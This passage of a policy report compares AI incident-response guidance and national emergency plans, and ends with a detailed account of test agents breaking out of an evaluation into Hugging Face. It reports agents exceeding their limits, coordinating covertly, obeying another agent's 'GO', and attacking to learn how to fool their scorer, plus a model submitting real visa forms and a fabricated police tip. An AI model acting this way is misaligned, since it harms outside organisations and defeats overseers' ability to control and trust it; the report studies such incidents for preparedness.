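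Much of this guidance would also work for incidents with other causes. A provider that finds a criminal among its customers also has to preserve logs, cut off access and warn the victims, and a hospital with a faulty model should test the repair before switching the model back on. Pausing every similar agent makes less sense when the problem is one customer, and training-safe recovery applies to hardly anyone outside AI labs.

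### The organisations that suffer the harm

The main public objection to the practices is that they address the laboratories whose agents escape but neglect the organisations those agents reach. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026. The author's own tally is more than 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an AI agent at the time. They included Hugging Face (an online library of AI models) and an Australian government health portal.

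The author identifies two gaps. The first is the exclusion of prompt injection, since a company that deploys agents has to deal with agents hijacked by attackers as well as agents that misbehave on their own. The second is that the list of things to monitor omits identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. A laboratory can revoke credentials it controls, but it can't revoke an access token that another company issued. That company has to revoke the token itself, and must first learn that it needs to.

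Evidence may also be lost before an organisation learns of a breach. Companies often keep logs for about 90 days, and according to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. If the notice had come slightly later, an organisation might already have deleted the records it needed. The author advises companies to keep logs longer, list every agent they use, and write notification terms into vendor contracts.

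The objection is partly fair. Laboratories following the practices would notify victims and share transcripts. Victims of a break-in also already have guidance because, as the author accepts, the event is an ordinary cybersecurity incident for them. A better example of the gap is a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. No one broke into a police computer, so a guide to intrusions would not have helped much, and the police department was neither training nor deploying an agent. The department needed a way to check the tip and a phone number at Anthropic.

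Mitiga sells security services, so the author has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need more protection. The incident tallies also depend on how the author counted. But whatever the exact numbers, a laboratory and the victim of its agent have different jobs, so a guide for one can't simply replace a guide for the other.

### Part A and a possible Part B

NIST set out its longer-term plans on 2 November 2026 in Internal Report 8621, a summary of the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice that announced the report, mentions attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The staff's slides in May had listed only the first two of these causes of harm.

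NIST plans to update SP 800-61 rather than replace it. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that go beyond their intended tasks during training and evaluation, which matches the scope of the October practices. NIST has set no deadlines. Without Part B, an organisation facing misuse or an ordinary malfunction can follow NIST's general life cycle but has no dedicated NIST response guide.

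These documents would separate incidents by setting as well as cause. If an agent breaks its limits during a laboratory test, the October practices apply. If the same agent later does so at an insurance company, the event could fall under Part B, although the insurer might also borrow from the practices. One advantage of sorting incidents by setting is that an organisation usually knows whether it was running a test before it knows why the agent misbehaved.

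The report warns that traditional cycles "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", in a passage quoted by MeriTalk. This is a stronger criticism of the common life cycle than anything in the practices. Workshop participants thought that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people respond. A technically secure system can also cause harm through a wrong answer or an unsafe decision, so a team that waits for a security alert may never start the cycle.

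Participants also found trouble within particular steps, as ExecutiveGov reported:

- Ordinary security monitoring may not capture a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour.
- Isolating one computer may not contain an agent that has access to several connected services.
- Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.
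- Vendors may hold the records that responders need, so contracts should settle access to them beforehand.

These are the views of workshop participants, and NIST did not test them experimentally. They also do not show that AI needs a different cycle. Responders would still have to detect the problem, contain it and recover, but they would need other tools and more automation at each step. Most of the difficulties also arise whatever the cause of the incident. An investigator needs a record of the model's version, inputs and actions whether a criminal used the model or it failed on its own. NIST plans to work on monitoring, logging and information sharing, which could support both parts of the guide and may give them more in common than the names of their stages do.

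Keeping more records also creates risks because, as participants pointed out, prompts, outputs and records of an agent's actions can contain sensitive information. The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October practices with their privacy duties and retention schedules before an incident happens.

### Other ways to divide the work

Version 1.0 of the AI incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, instead combines a general framework with separate playbooks for particular kinds of incident. It mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. This resembles an all-hazards plan with hazard-specific annexes, but only for hazards that a security team would recognise as attacks. A hospital whose model gives bad advice without any attacker could use the general framework, but would have to write its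 own playbook.

At the May workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a division of AI failures by intent. Unintentional failures include user error, discrimination, unauthorised decisions and data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stop resembling the data it learned from. Intentional failures include backdoors, poisoned data and model extraction.

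Dividing incidents by intent would group misuse with attacks on AI, because a criminal who uses a working chatbot to plan a fraud acts deliberately. NIST groups misuse with malfunction because in both cases the AI system contributes to the harm instead of being its target. Investigators and police would probably prefer to keep all the deliberate acts together, since they have a culprit to find. A safety team at an AI company might prefer NIST's grouping, because the team has to work out in both cases why the model produced something harmful. Under NIST's grouping, Part B would need different instructions for misuse and malfunction, since a programming error isn't a matter for the police.

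Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) avoids some of this difficulty. Its approach to incident response, AI-IRS, assumes that incidents are inevitable. Japan AISI argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. AI-IRS therefore assesses systems on observability (how well people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (how well they can contain it).

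Suppose a bank's AI system starts rejecting good loan applications. If staff can see which decisions are affected and can switch off the lending function alone, the bank can keep its fraud checks and customer service running. Otherwise it might have to suspend everything, the kind of excessive shutdown that Japan AISI wants to avoid. Staff can check for both abilities before they know whether an attacker or a bad update caused the problem, and managers can check before anything goes wrong.

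The two criteria do not establish, for example, whether to call the police, warn other users of the model or preserve evidence against a suspect. According to Japan AISI's summary, AI-IRS is not a list of best practices. Its readers, who include senior managers, security response teams and policymakers, would still have to write the procedures themselves.

| Guide | Causes it covers | What it shares between them |
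|---|---|---|
| SP 800-61, revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues | Cybersecurity incidents, which include attacks on AI systems | One life cycle for all incidents |
| NIST's planned Part A | Cybersecurity incidents involving AI | A common parent guide, SP 800-61 |
| NIST's possible Part B | Misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions | The same parent guide as Part A |
| Key Practices, by NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incidents, mainly in training and evaluation | Five stages that build on SP 800-61 |
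| Coalition for Secure AI framework, version 1.0 | Mainly attacks on AI systems | A general framework, with separate playbooks |
| AI-IRS, by Japan AISI | AI incidents, including unexplained decisions and uncontrolled behaviour | Two criteria, observability and controllability |

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers, distinguishes information sharing, reporting and response. For example, a developer that discovers a new way to hijack agents might warn its competitors, which is information sharing. It might also have to tell a government agency what happened to its customers, which is reporting. It would still have to stop the hijacked agents, which is response.

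The distinction makes a single framework seem more feasible for reporting incidents than for responding to them. Sharing warnings poses a different problem, because a warning detailed enough to help other developers might also help an attacker who obtains it.

Even a common reporting office would need to ask different questions depending on an incident's cause. A conventional security report focuses on which system an intruder compromised. The US agencies want voluntary reports of control incidents to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment steps and the effects. Most of those details would apply to a malfunction too, but a misuse report would also need to describe the person behind it.

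The agencies ask companies to file legally required reports before voluntary ones. If an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's server, its developer may have to send a cybersecurity report to CISA before sending a voluntary account of the agent's behaviour to NIST and the NSA.

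## Where do AI incidents fit in national emergency plans, and who takes charge?

Once a developer has reported an incident, someone in government has to decide how to respond. Emergency plans usually name the lead ministry in advance, such as health for an epidemic or energy for a fuel shortage. AI incidents are harder to assign because the same model could help a criminal attack a bank, give a hospital wrong advice or escape from a test. The company that can switch the model off may also never have dealt with the officials responsible for banks or hospitals. A government needs both someone to lead the response and the legal power to make the developer act, and it can easily have only one of these.

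Most governments are at an early stage of preparing for AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. A country with a secret plan would score badly, though a plan that companies and hospitals have never seen would be of limited use in an emergency.

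### China's national plan and its guidelines for providers

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as an area that needs mass monitoring and prevention. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

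The listing puts AI incidents into an emergency system that China has been building since the early 2000s. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: authorities try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, watch for signs of one and raise the alarm, contain it and rescue people, and then rebuild. Officials have used the same phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. This shared structure is close to FEMA's idea of a base plan. But the listing doesn't specify whom a provincial official should call about a misbehaving model, or what to ask for.

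TC260, a national standards committee, issued more detailed guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. They sort security incidents into ten categories, taken from an existing national standard, and four levels of severity. The categories include both AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare before an emergency, monitor their models' inputs and outputs continuously, act quickly when they find an emergency, and assess their response afterwards. A provider would therefore go through the same four phases whether a customer was misusing its model or an intruder had altered it.

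The guidelines are advisory, and providers' firmer obligations come from elsewhere. Rules from 2023 require companies to register models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 also calls for providers to have a way to respond rapidly to emergencies. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, in areas such as content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability.

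Zhang and colleagues conclude that these measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do little to prevent catastrophes. A separate TC260 framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is non-binding and fairly general. China's national plan therefore groups AI with earthquakes, but its detailed procedures are suited to chatbot providers. To fill the gap, Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

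Their proposal is mostly about prevention. They compare it to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in the equivalent of fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest that developers restrict access to the model causing the emergency, and that companies that rent out computing power cut off the hardware a runaway model would need. Both suggestions are sensible, but someone still has to order these steps.

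China's government probably has the power to do so. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article for Project Syndicate, Lee and Hedlin point to its broad authority over technology companies. They add that the Cyberspace Administration recently required safety tests, traceable models and protections against loss of control. These requirements go some way beyond the measures Zhang and colleagues describe. But oversight of AI is split between the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the national planning commission and others, and China has no specialised central body for AI safety that could advise all of them.

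These arrangements had a small test in early 2026, when Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of misleading instructions, faulty configuration and malicious takeover. Central regulators restricted the agent's use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

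The restriction helped against both error and attack, so the regulators did not need to decide which was the bigger danger. They also acted through the agent's users, whom the state controls, so they needed no power over the software's developers. Acting through users would not work against a model running on computers abroad. OpenClaw was also a minor problem by the standards of the national plan, and several agencies could issue warnings in parallel without anyone taking overall charge.

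### Is an AI incident a cyber incident?

Australia's crisis management framework sets out arrangements for particular hazards, each with its own leaders and national plan. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government committed to handling AI incidents within this framework. It said it was preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and evaluating how AI harms fit the existing arrangements.

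Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, of the policy charity Good Ancestors, argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that AI incidents fit poorly into Australia's crisis framework. Without a plan of their own, AI incidents could be handled as cyber incidents, the closest existing category. The cybersecurity minister would then lead, the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate, and officials would follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan. But the framework defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon has no such effect. If a model evades its operator and copies itself, Grundy and Sadler say the harm comes from what the model does on its own, with no compromised system involved.

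The first example is the stronger one. Cybersecurity staff know little about pathogens, and their plan is written for incidents where there is a network to repair. In the second example, a model that copies itself has to run somewhere, and if it runs on machines it has broken into, their owners have an ordinary cyber incident. A security team would be useful even if it could not explain the model's behaviour. The cyber label is therefore incomplete more often than it is wrong.

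One of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's health portal, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia. Because the breach was an intrusion, a cybersecurity minister would have been a reasonable choice to lead the response. The problem was the delay, which a different lead minister would not have shortened, though an established contact at OpenAI might have.

Grundy and Sadler propose building such contacts before a crisis. They want the government to name AI incidents as a category in the framework and write a dedicated AI crisis plan. In a crisis, the National Coordination Mechanism, through which the government convenes the organisations it needs, could call in AI developers, data centre operators and safety experts. Most of these have never worked with Australia's emergency managers.

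The plan would also list actions such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service to an earlier version, isolating affected systems or asking data centres to intervene. For each action, officials would agree beforehand who can authorise it and what else would stop working. This amounts to a hazard-specific annex for source control, while the existing framework still handles the effects. Grundy and Sadler would use the same plan for misuse, loss of control and unforeseen failures. They sort incidents by the technology involved and leave the assembled experts to work out the cause.

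Grundy and Sadler are less sure that the government could enforce its decisions. Australian law gives officials a working relationship with the owners of critical infrastructure and, in some cases, the power to step in. Grundy and Sadler want a review to ensure that these arrangements clearly cover large AI data centres and other essential AI services. Even then, a developer in California could be outside the reach of Australian law, so they also want practical lines of communication with the United States.

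They describe China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis and urge Australia to follow it. Zhang and colleagues' account suggests China is less advanced than that. Australia could quite easily list AI incidents in its own emergency plan, as China has, but it would have to work out for itself how officials and developers should handle a catastrophe.

### Britain's lead departments and the missing emergency powers

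Britain has kept its system of lead departments, which handle planning, response and recovery. The Cabinet Office's progress report *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (July 2026) argues that this system puts people with the right expertise, relationships and powers in charge. Since 2025, a COBR Directorate, named after the rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, has combined long-term preparation with short-term crisis management across departments.

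Under the lead-department model, a different department could take charge of each AI incident. The health department would presumably handle a faulty diagnostic system, and the Treasury an AI-assisted attack on banks. Each would know the affected sector, but not necessarily the AI's developer. During Covid-19, the lead-department model also allowed some departments to treat the effects of the pandemic as somebody else's job.

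In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, argued that the government also lacked the legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Nathan Gevao summarises its report for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Centre called the existing safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. It wanted a planned AI bill to give ministers emergency powers to demand information from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and the government would test the country's readiness in regular exercises with leading developers.

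A power to demand information is useful whatever the cause of an incident, because officials need the developer's records to find out what the cause is. A power to restrict access is harder to use well before they know, since withdrawing a model from everyone makes little sense if the problem is one criminal, who might have another supplier anyway. If Parliament grants these powers together, it could reasonably set a lower threshold for demanding information than for restricting access.

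The Centre modelled its proposals on Britain's approach to biological security, and wanted a national AI security strategy to match the biological one. This would fit the government's current practice, since the Cabinet Office describes its approach as "all hazards" but keeps a separate strategy for biological risks, partly because of Covid-19.

The government has strengthened its general emergency planning since the Centre's report. According to the Cabinet Office, the government held Britain's largest ever pandemic exercise, gave the centre of government a stronger role in emergencies that affect every department, and asked for views ahead of a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for responding to crises. The Cabinet Office is more tentative about AI, which it discusses among longer-term challenges. It mentions jobs, social trust, deepfakes and cyberattacks,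 and says it is still exploring these issues.

That description is reasonable for slow damage to trust or employment, but the Centre was worried about an acute incident in which a minister needs an answer from a company within hours. The Cabinet Office's examples of recent cross-government responses include storms, terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and an evacuation of British nationals after a hantavirus outbreak, but no AI incident. Officials are well practised at coordinating departments, and the review of the Act might be a chance to consider what they could order an AI company to do.

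### American reporting duties without a response plan

The United States already prepares for severe cyberattacks. *The US has drawn up emergency plans* (seemorerocks), a repost of a Newsweek report, describes plans for a "black"-level attack, one that could threaten the government's stability, cripple critical infrastructure or put lives at risk. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA gave its staff guidance in November 2026 on major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. Planners who define an emergency by its effects could apply such plans to an AI agent that shuts down a power grid. The plans would be less helpful if a model were teaching people to make a pathogen.

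The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues that reporting AI incidents is different from responding to them. It says that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report incidents, but that "no federal plan governs what happens" when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. New York's law, however, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The main claim, about the federal government, can be checked against a year of federal activity.

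*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by CNAS, a Washington think tank, described the White House's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that left open who had the authority to do what. It recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, lead the federal government's work on AI risks. It also called for AI companies to help CISA update its response playbooks, and for officials to draw up a plan for compulsory information sharing in case voluntary sharing failed. Lee and Hedlin put the Center's annual budget at only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

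The administration relied on cooperation instead. In June, GovExec (2026) described an executive order that encouraged developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release. The same month, an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed defence-focused preparedness plans and exercises for crises involving advanced AI.

In response to AI incidents, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first case was a control incident. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications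 between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident.

Clayton's response shows what a federal leader can do without a specific law. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he says that officials immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He also denies that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." This rule is useful for a task force because officials know whom to call before anyone knows why the agent acted. But patching is a remedy for intrusions, and the State Department, which said it had not suffered one, needed to know which applications to discard.

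The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The President's science advisers will study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". One study will therefore cover both misuse and control incidents. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

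Responsibilities were more fragmented. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the task force set up committees for reporting and response, for protecting critical infrastructure, and for law enforcement and accountability. The Justice Department formed its own task force to coordinate cases across the department. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes that task force's main targets as misuse by foreign states, transnational criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors are well suited to handling fraud, but they can do little for a hospital whose AI system has failed without anyone breaking the law.

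The White House task force did not include CISA, which works with the operators of power, water and transport systems. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. Their concern is reasonable because operators manage the effects of an incident, and a task force that talks mostly to AI companies, which control the source, may not hear about those effects.

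Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, stalled in Congress. Leading companies signed a White House accord in September that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to report to regulators. The task force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

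The Super Intelligence Force may recommend reporting rules for AI laboratories. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says that its charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. That list covers attacks and misuse more obviously than malfunction. So does Clayton's remit, which Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes as producing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Officials might not think of a model that gives wrong doses as a threat, even though it is dangerous.

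The recommendations were still to come on 3 December 2026, when one of its authors reposted *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026). The 120 days end in February 2027. The Future Society's claim therefore still looked correct in early December, although the federal government had by then chosen a person to take charge and started to write a plan. Neither he nor the companies could yet know what the plan would require.

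### Who leads and who can compel

| Country | Who leads | Power over developers | Does the lead change with the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several agencies share oversight of AI, within a general emergency system | Broad | Unclear, though the provider guidelines use the same phases throughout |
| Australia | The minister for the hazard, possibly the cybersecurity minister | Uncertain, especially over foreign companies | It changes with the hazard |
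| United Kingdom | The lead department for the risk, with the COBR Directorate coordinating | Too weak, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | It changes with the risk |
| United States | The Super Intelligence Force coordinates, and the Justice Department pursues misuse | Mostly voluntary at federal level | Partly, since crimes go to prosecutors |

China's government can give orders to AI companies, but it has no single agency for AI safety, so agencies might lose time in a fast incident agreeing who should act. The US government has an obvious leader in Clayton, who could act at once. But he has few powers specific to AI, and a company that disagreed with him might challenge him legally.

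Australia and Britain mostly sort emergencies by hazard, so a health minister can start moving patients before anyone knows the cause. The weakness is that the developer might receive calls from the health department, the cybersecurity agency and the police on the same morning, each with different demands. One solution is to leave the response with the ministry that handles the effects and have a single office deal with the developer, whatever the cause. Grundy and Sadler's plan would come fairly close, but the office would still need legal powers like those the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants for Britain.

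### Warning another country

An AI agent in one country can damage computers in another before either government hears about it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed on a wider dialogue about AI, and the White House expected the two governments to meet for it by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

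*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 10 November that the dialogue had begun. The two governments were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. They also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani agency Report, cites the official text of the speech. It gives the same account and adds that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

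Trump and Xi met in China later that month. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The channel had more official backing than this agreement because both the White House and the Treasury had announced it, though neither announcement showed that it was working.

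Lee and Hedlin see a more basic problem in that neither government currently gets the information it needs from its own companies. American developers have no federal duty to report, and Chinese reports may go to any of several agencies. A hotline official in Washington can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent that its developer hasn't reported. The hotline therefore depends on how incidents are reported within each country, and a national reporting duty would improve it more than upgrading the line itself.

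Governments could use the channel to warn each other about any kind of incident, but they would most likely use it for accidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, Washington would have a strong reason to call and explain that nobody had ordered an attack, but it would not call if its own spies had used an AI system to break in. Beijing might doubt the explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same, so it would want some evidence with the warning. The channel gives neither government any power over the other's developers, so it can help stop the agent only by getting a warning to someone who can stop it.

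### Extending the institutions that already exist

Chatham House, a British policy institute, proposes building on existing international bodies. It argues that crises rarely lead governments to create new institutions and more often push them to use the ones they have. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, could extend its crisis coordination arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. The UN's Office on Digital and Emerging Technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Organisations can adopt such protocols within their own mandates, without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty.

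Chatham House's best precedent for preparing early is a treaty amendment. American officials drafted a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, years before other governments were ready to accept one. When agreement became possible in 2016, the existing draft helped them move quickly. Chatham House wants similar drafts for AI, in separate modules that governments can combine to suit the crisis. The precedent supports drafting early, but it is weaker evidence about speed in an emergency, because the negotiators who used the draft did not have to act within hours.

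The Financial Stability Board would work much like a functional annex. If an AI trading system caused a market panic, central banks would have to keep money flowing whether the cause was a criminal, a bug or an agent outside its operator's control. Central bankers also already know one another. But the Board does not supervise AI developers and cannot stop a model, so the system that started the panic could still be trading while the Board managed the response.

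For source control, Chatham House recommends giving national governments contingency powers that take effect automatically when preset conditions are met. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily limit a company's operations and alert other countries. Courts and public scrutiny would restrain them, to keep an emergency from becoming an excuse for unlimited power. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed similar powers, but without the automatic start. Automatic powers would save time, but they would commit a government to act on the first signs of an incident, which might be misleading.

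Chatham House also wants AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to have a formal role in crises. The institutes already work with leading developers and with one another, so they could supply the specialists that a health or finance ministry lacks. Allied countries could form joint rapid-response teams from the institutes' staff, much as the World Health Organization gathers doctors from several countries during an outbreak. Chatham House would start with allies because they already trust one another enough to share intelligence. That would leave China out of the teams, so the United States and China would still need their own channel. A visiting team would have no authority of its own over a developer, so it could access the model only if the company consented or the law of the country where the company operates allowed it.

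## Can responders tell misuse, malfunction and loss of control apart?

A visiting team that got access to a misbehaving model would still have to find out which system acted, who directed it (if anyone did) and why it acted as it did. These questions need different evidence and matter to different people, though people often combine them when they ask for "the cause". The police mostly want to know who was behind an incident, while an engineer deciding whether to switch the model back on wants to know why it misbehaved.

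Investigators have to find that somebody directed the system to do harm before they can call an incident misuse. They can call it a malfunction only if they have ruled that out and have some idea of how the system failed. Responders may discover a loss of control just by trying to stop the system.

### How other emergencies deal with cause

After an earthquake, seismometers locate the source within minutes, and rescuers rarely need to know more about the cause, even when people are responsible. In March 2019 a panel appointed by the South Korean government concluded that a geothermal energy project had triggered the Pohang earthquake of November 2017. The finding mattered for compensation, but rescuers had not needed it.

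In an epidemic, doctors need to identify the pathogen, and laboratories can now do this quickly. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, less than two weeks after China reported the first cluster of cases, which gave vaccine developers a starting point. Researchers still disagree about where the virus came from, but hospitals haven't had to wait for the answer to treat patients.

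Lorries and rail wagons that carry dangerous chemicals often display a number identifying the load. North American fire crews look it up in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which the US, Canadian and Mexican governments publish. If a crew can't identify the load, it can use Guide 111, which covers mixed or unidentified cargo. The crew can start responding before it knows who or what caused the spill.

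Cyberattacks are the closest comparison. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The British and American governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. By then, companies had rebuilt their computers without an official answer about who had attacked them.

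Responders usually have to identify the hazard early and can leave blame and motive until later. This is harder in AI incidents because a break-in by one model can look much like a break-in by another, so the victim may be unable to identify the system. The reason for the system's behaviour can also affect what it does next, which isn't true of a chemical.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, its agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack software and bring back a short piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

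| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Responders trace the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an autonomous AI system and says it doesn't know which model was involved |
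| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |

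On 16 July Hugging Face suggested that the intruder might have been using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Either would have been misuse, but both guesses were wrong. The mistake did little harm because Hugging Face had already closed the route the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to the police.

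Identifying the agents required evidence from both companies. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would probably not have been enough to identify the agents, because an intruder could have been working through a hijacked OpenAI machine.

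No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its assigned target.

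The agents did give each other orders, though. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because the attack looked unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". An investigator who had only that agent's log would find an instruction from outside the agent and might suspect prompt injection.

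The explanation of the agents' motive, meaning the goal that appears in their logged reasoning, changed over the following weeks. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation eight days later. METR found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

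OpenAI's summary, published the same day as METR's findings, still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, although it also says that most agents already had the flag. The agents' motive matters because a developer can hide the answers better if agents only want answers, but if they want to deceive the scorer, the developer also has to ask whether they have altered the records that investigators rely on.

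The agents' motive does not explain why they went to such lengths. OpenAI points to four habits: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. People also contributed, since OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products and its staff let the run continue after the June alert.

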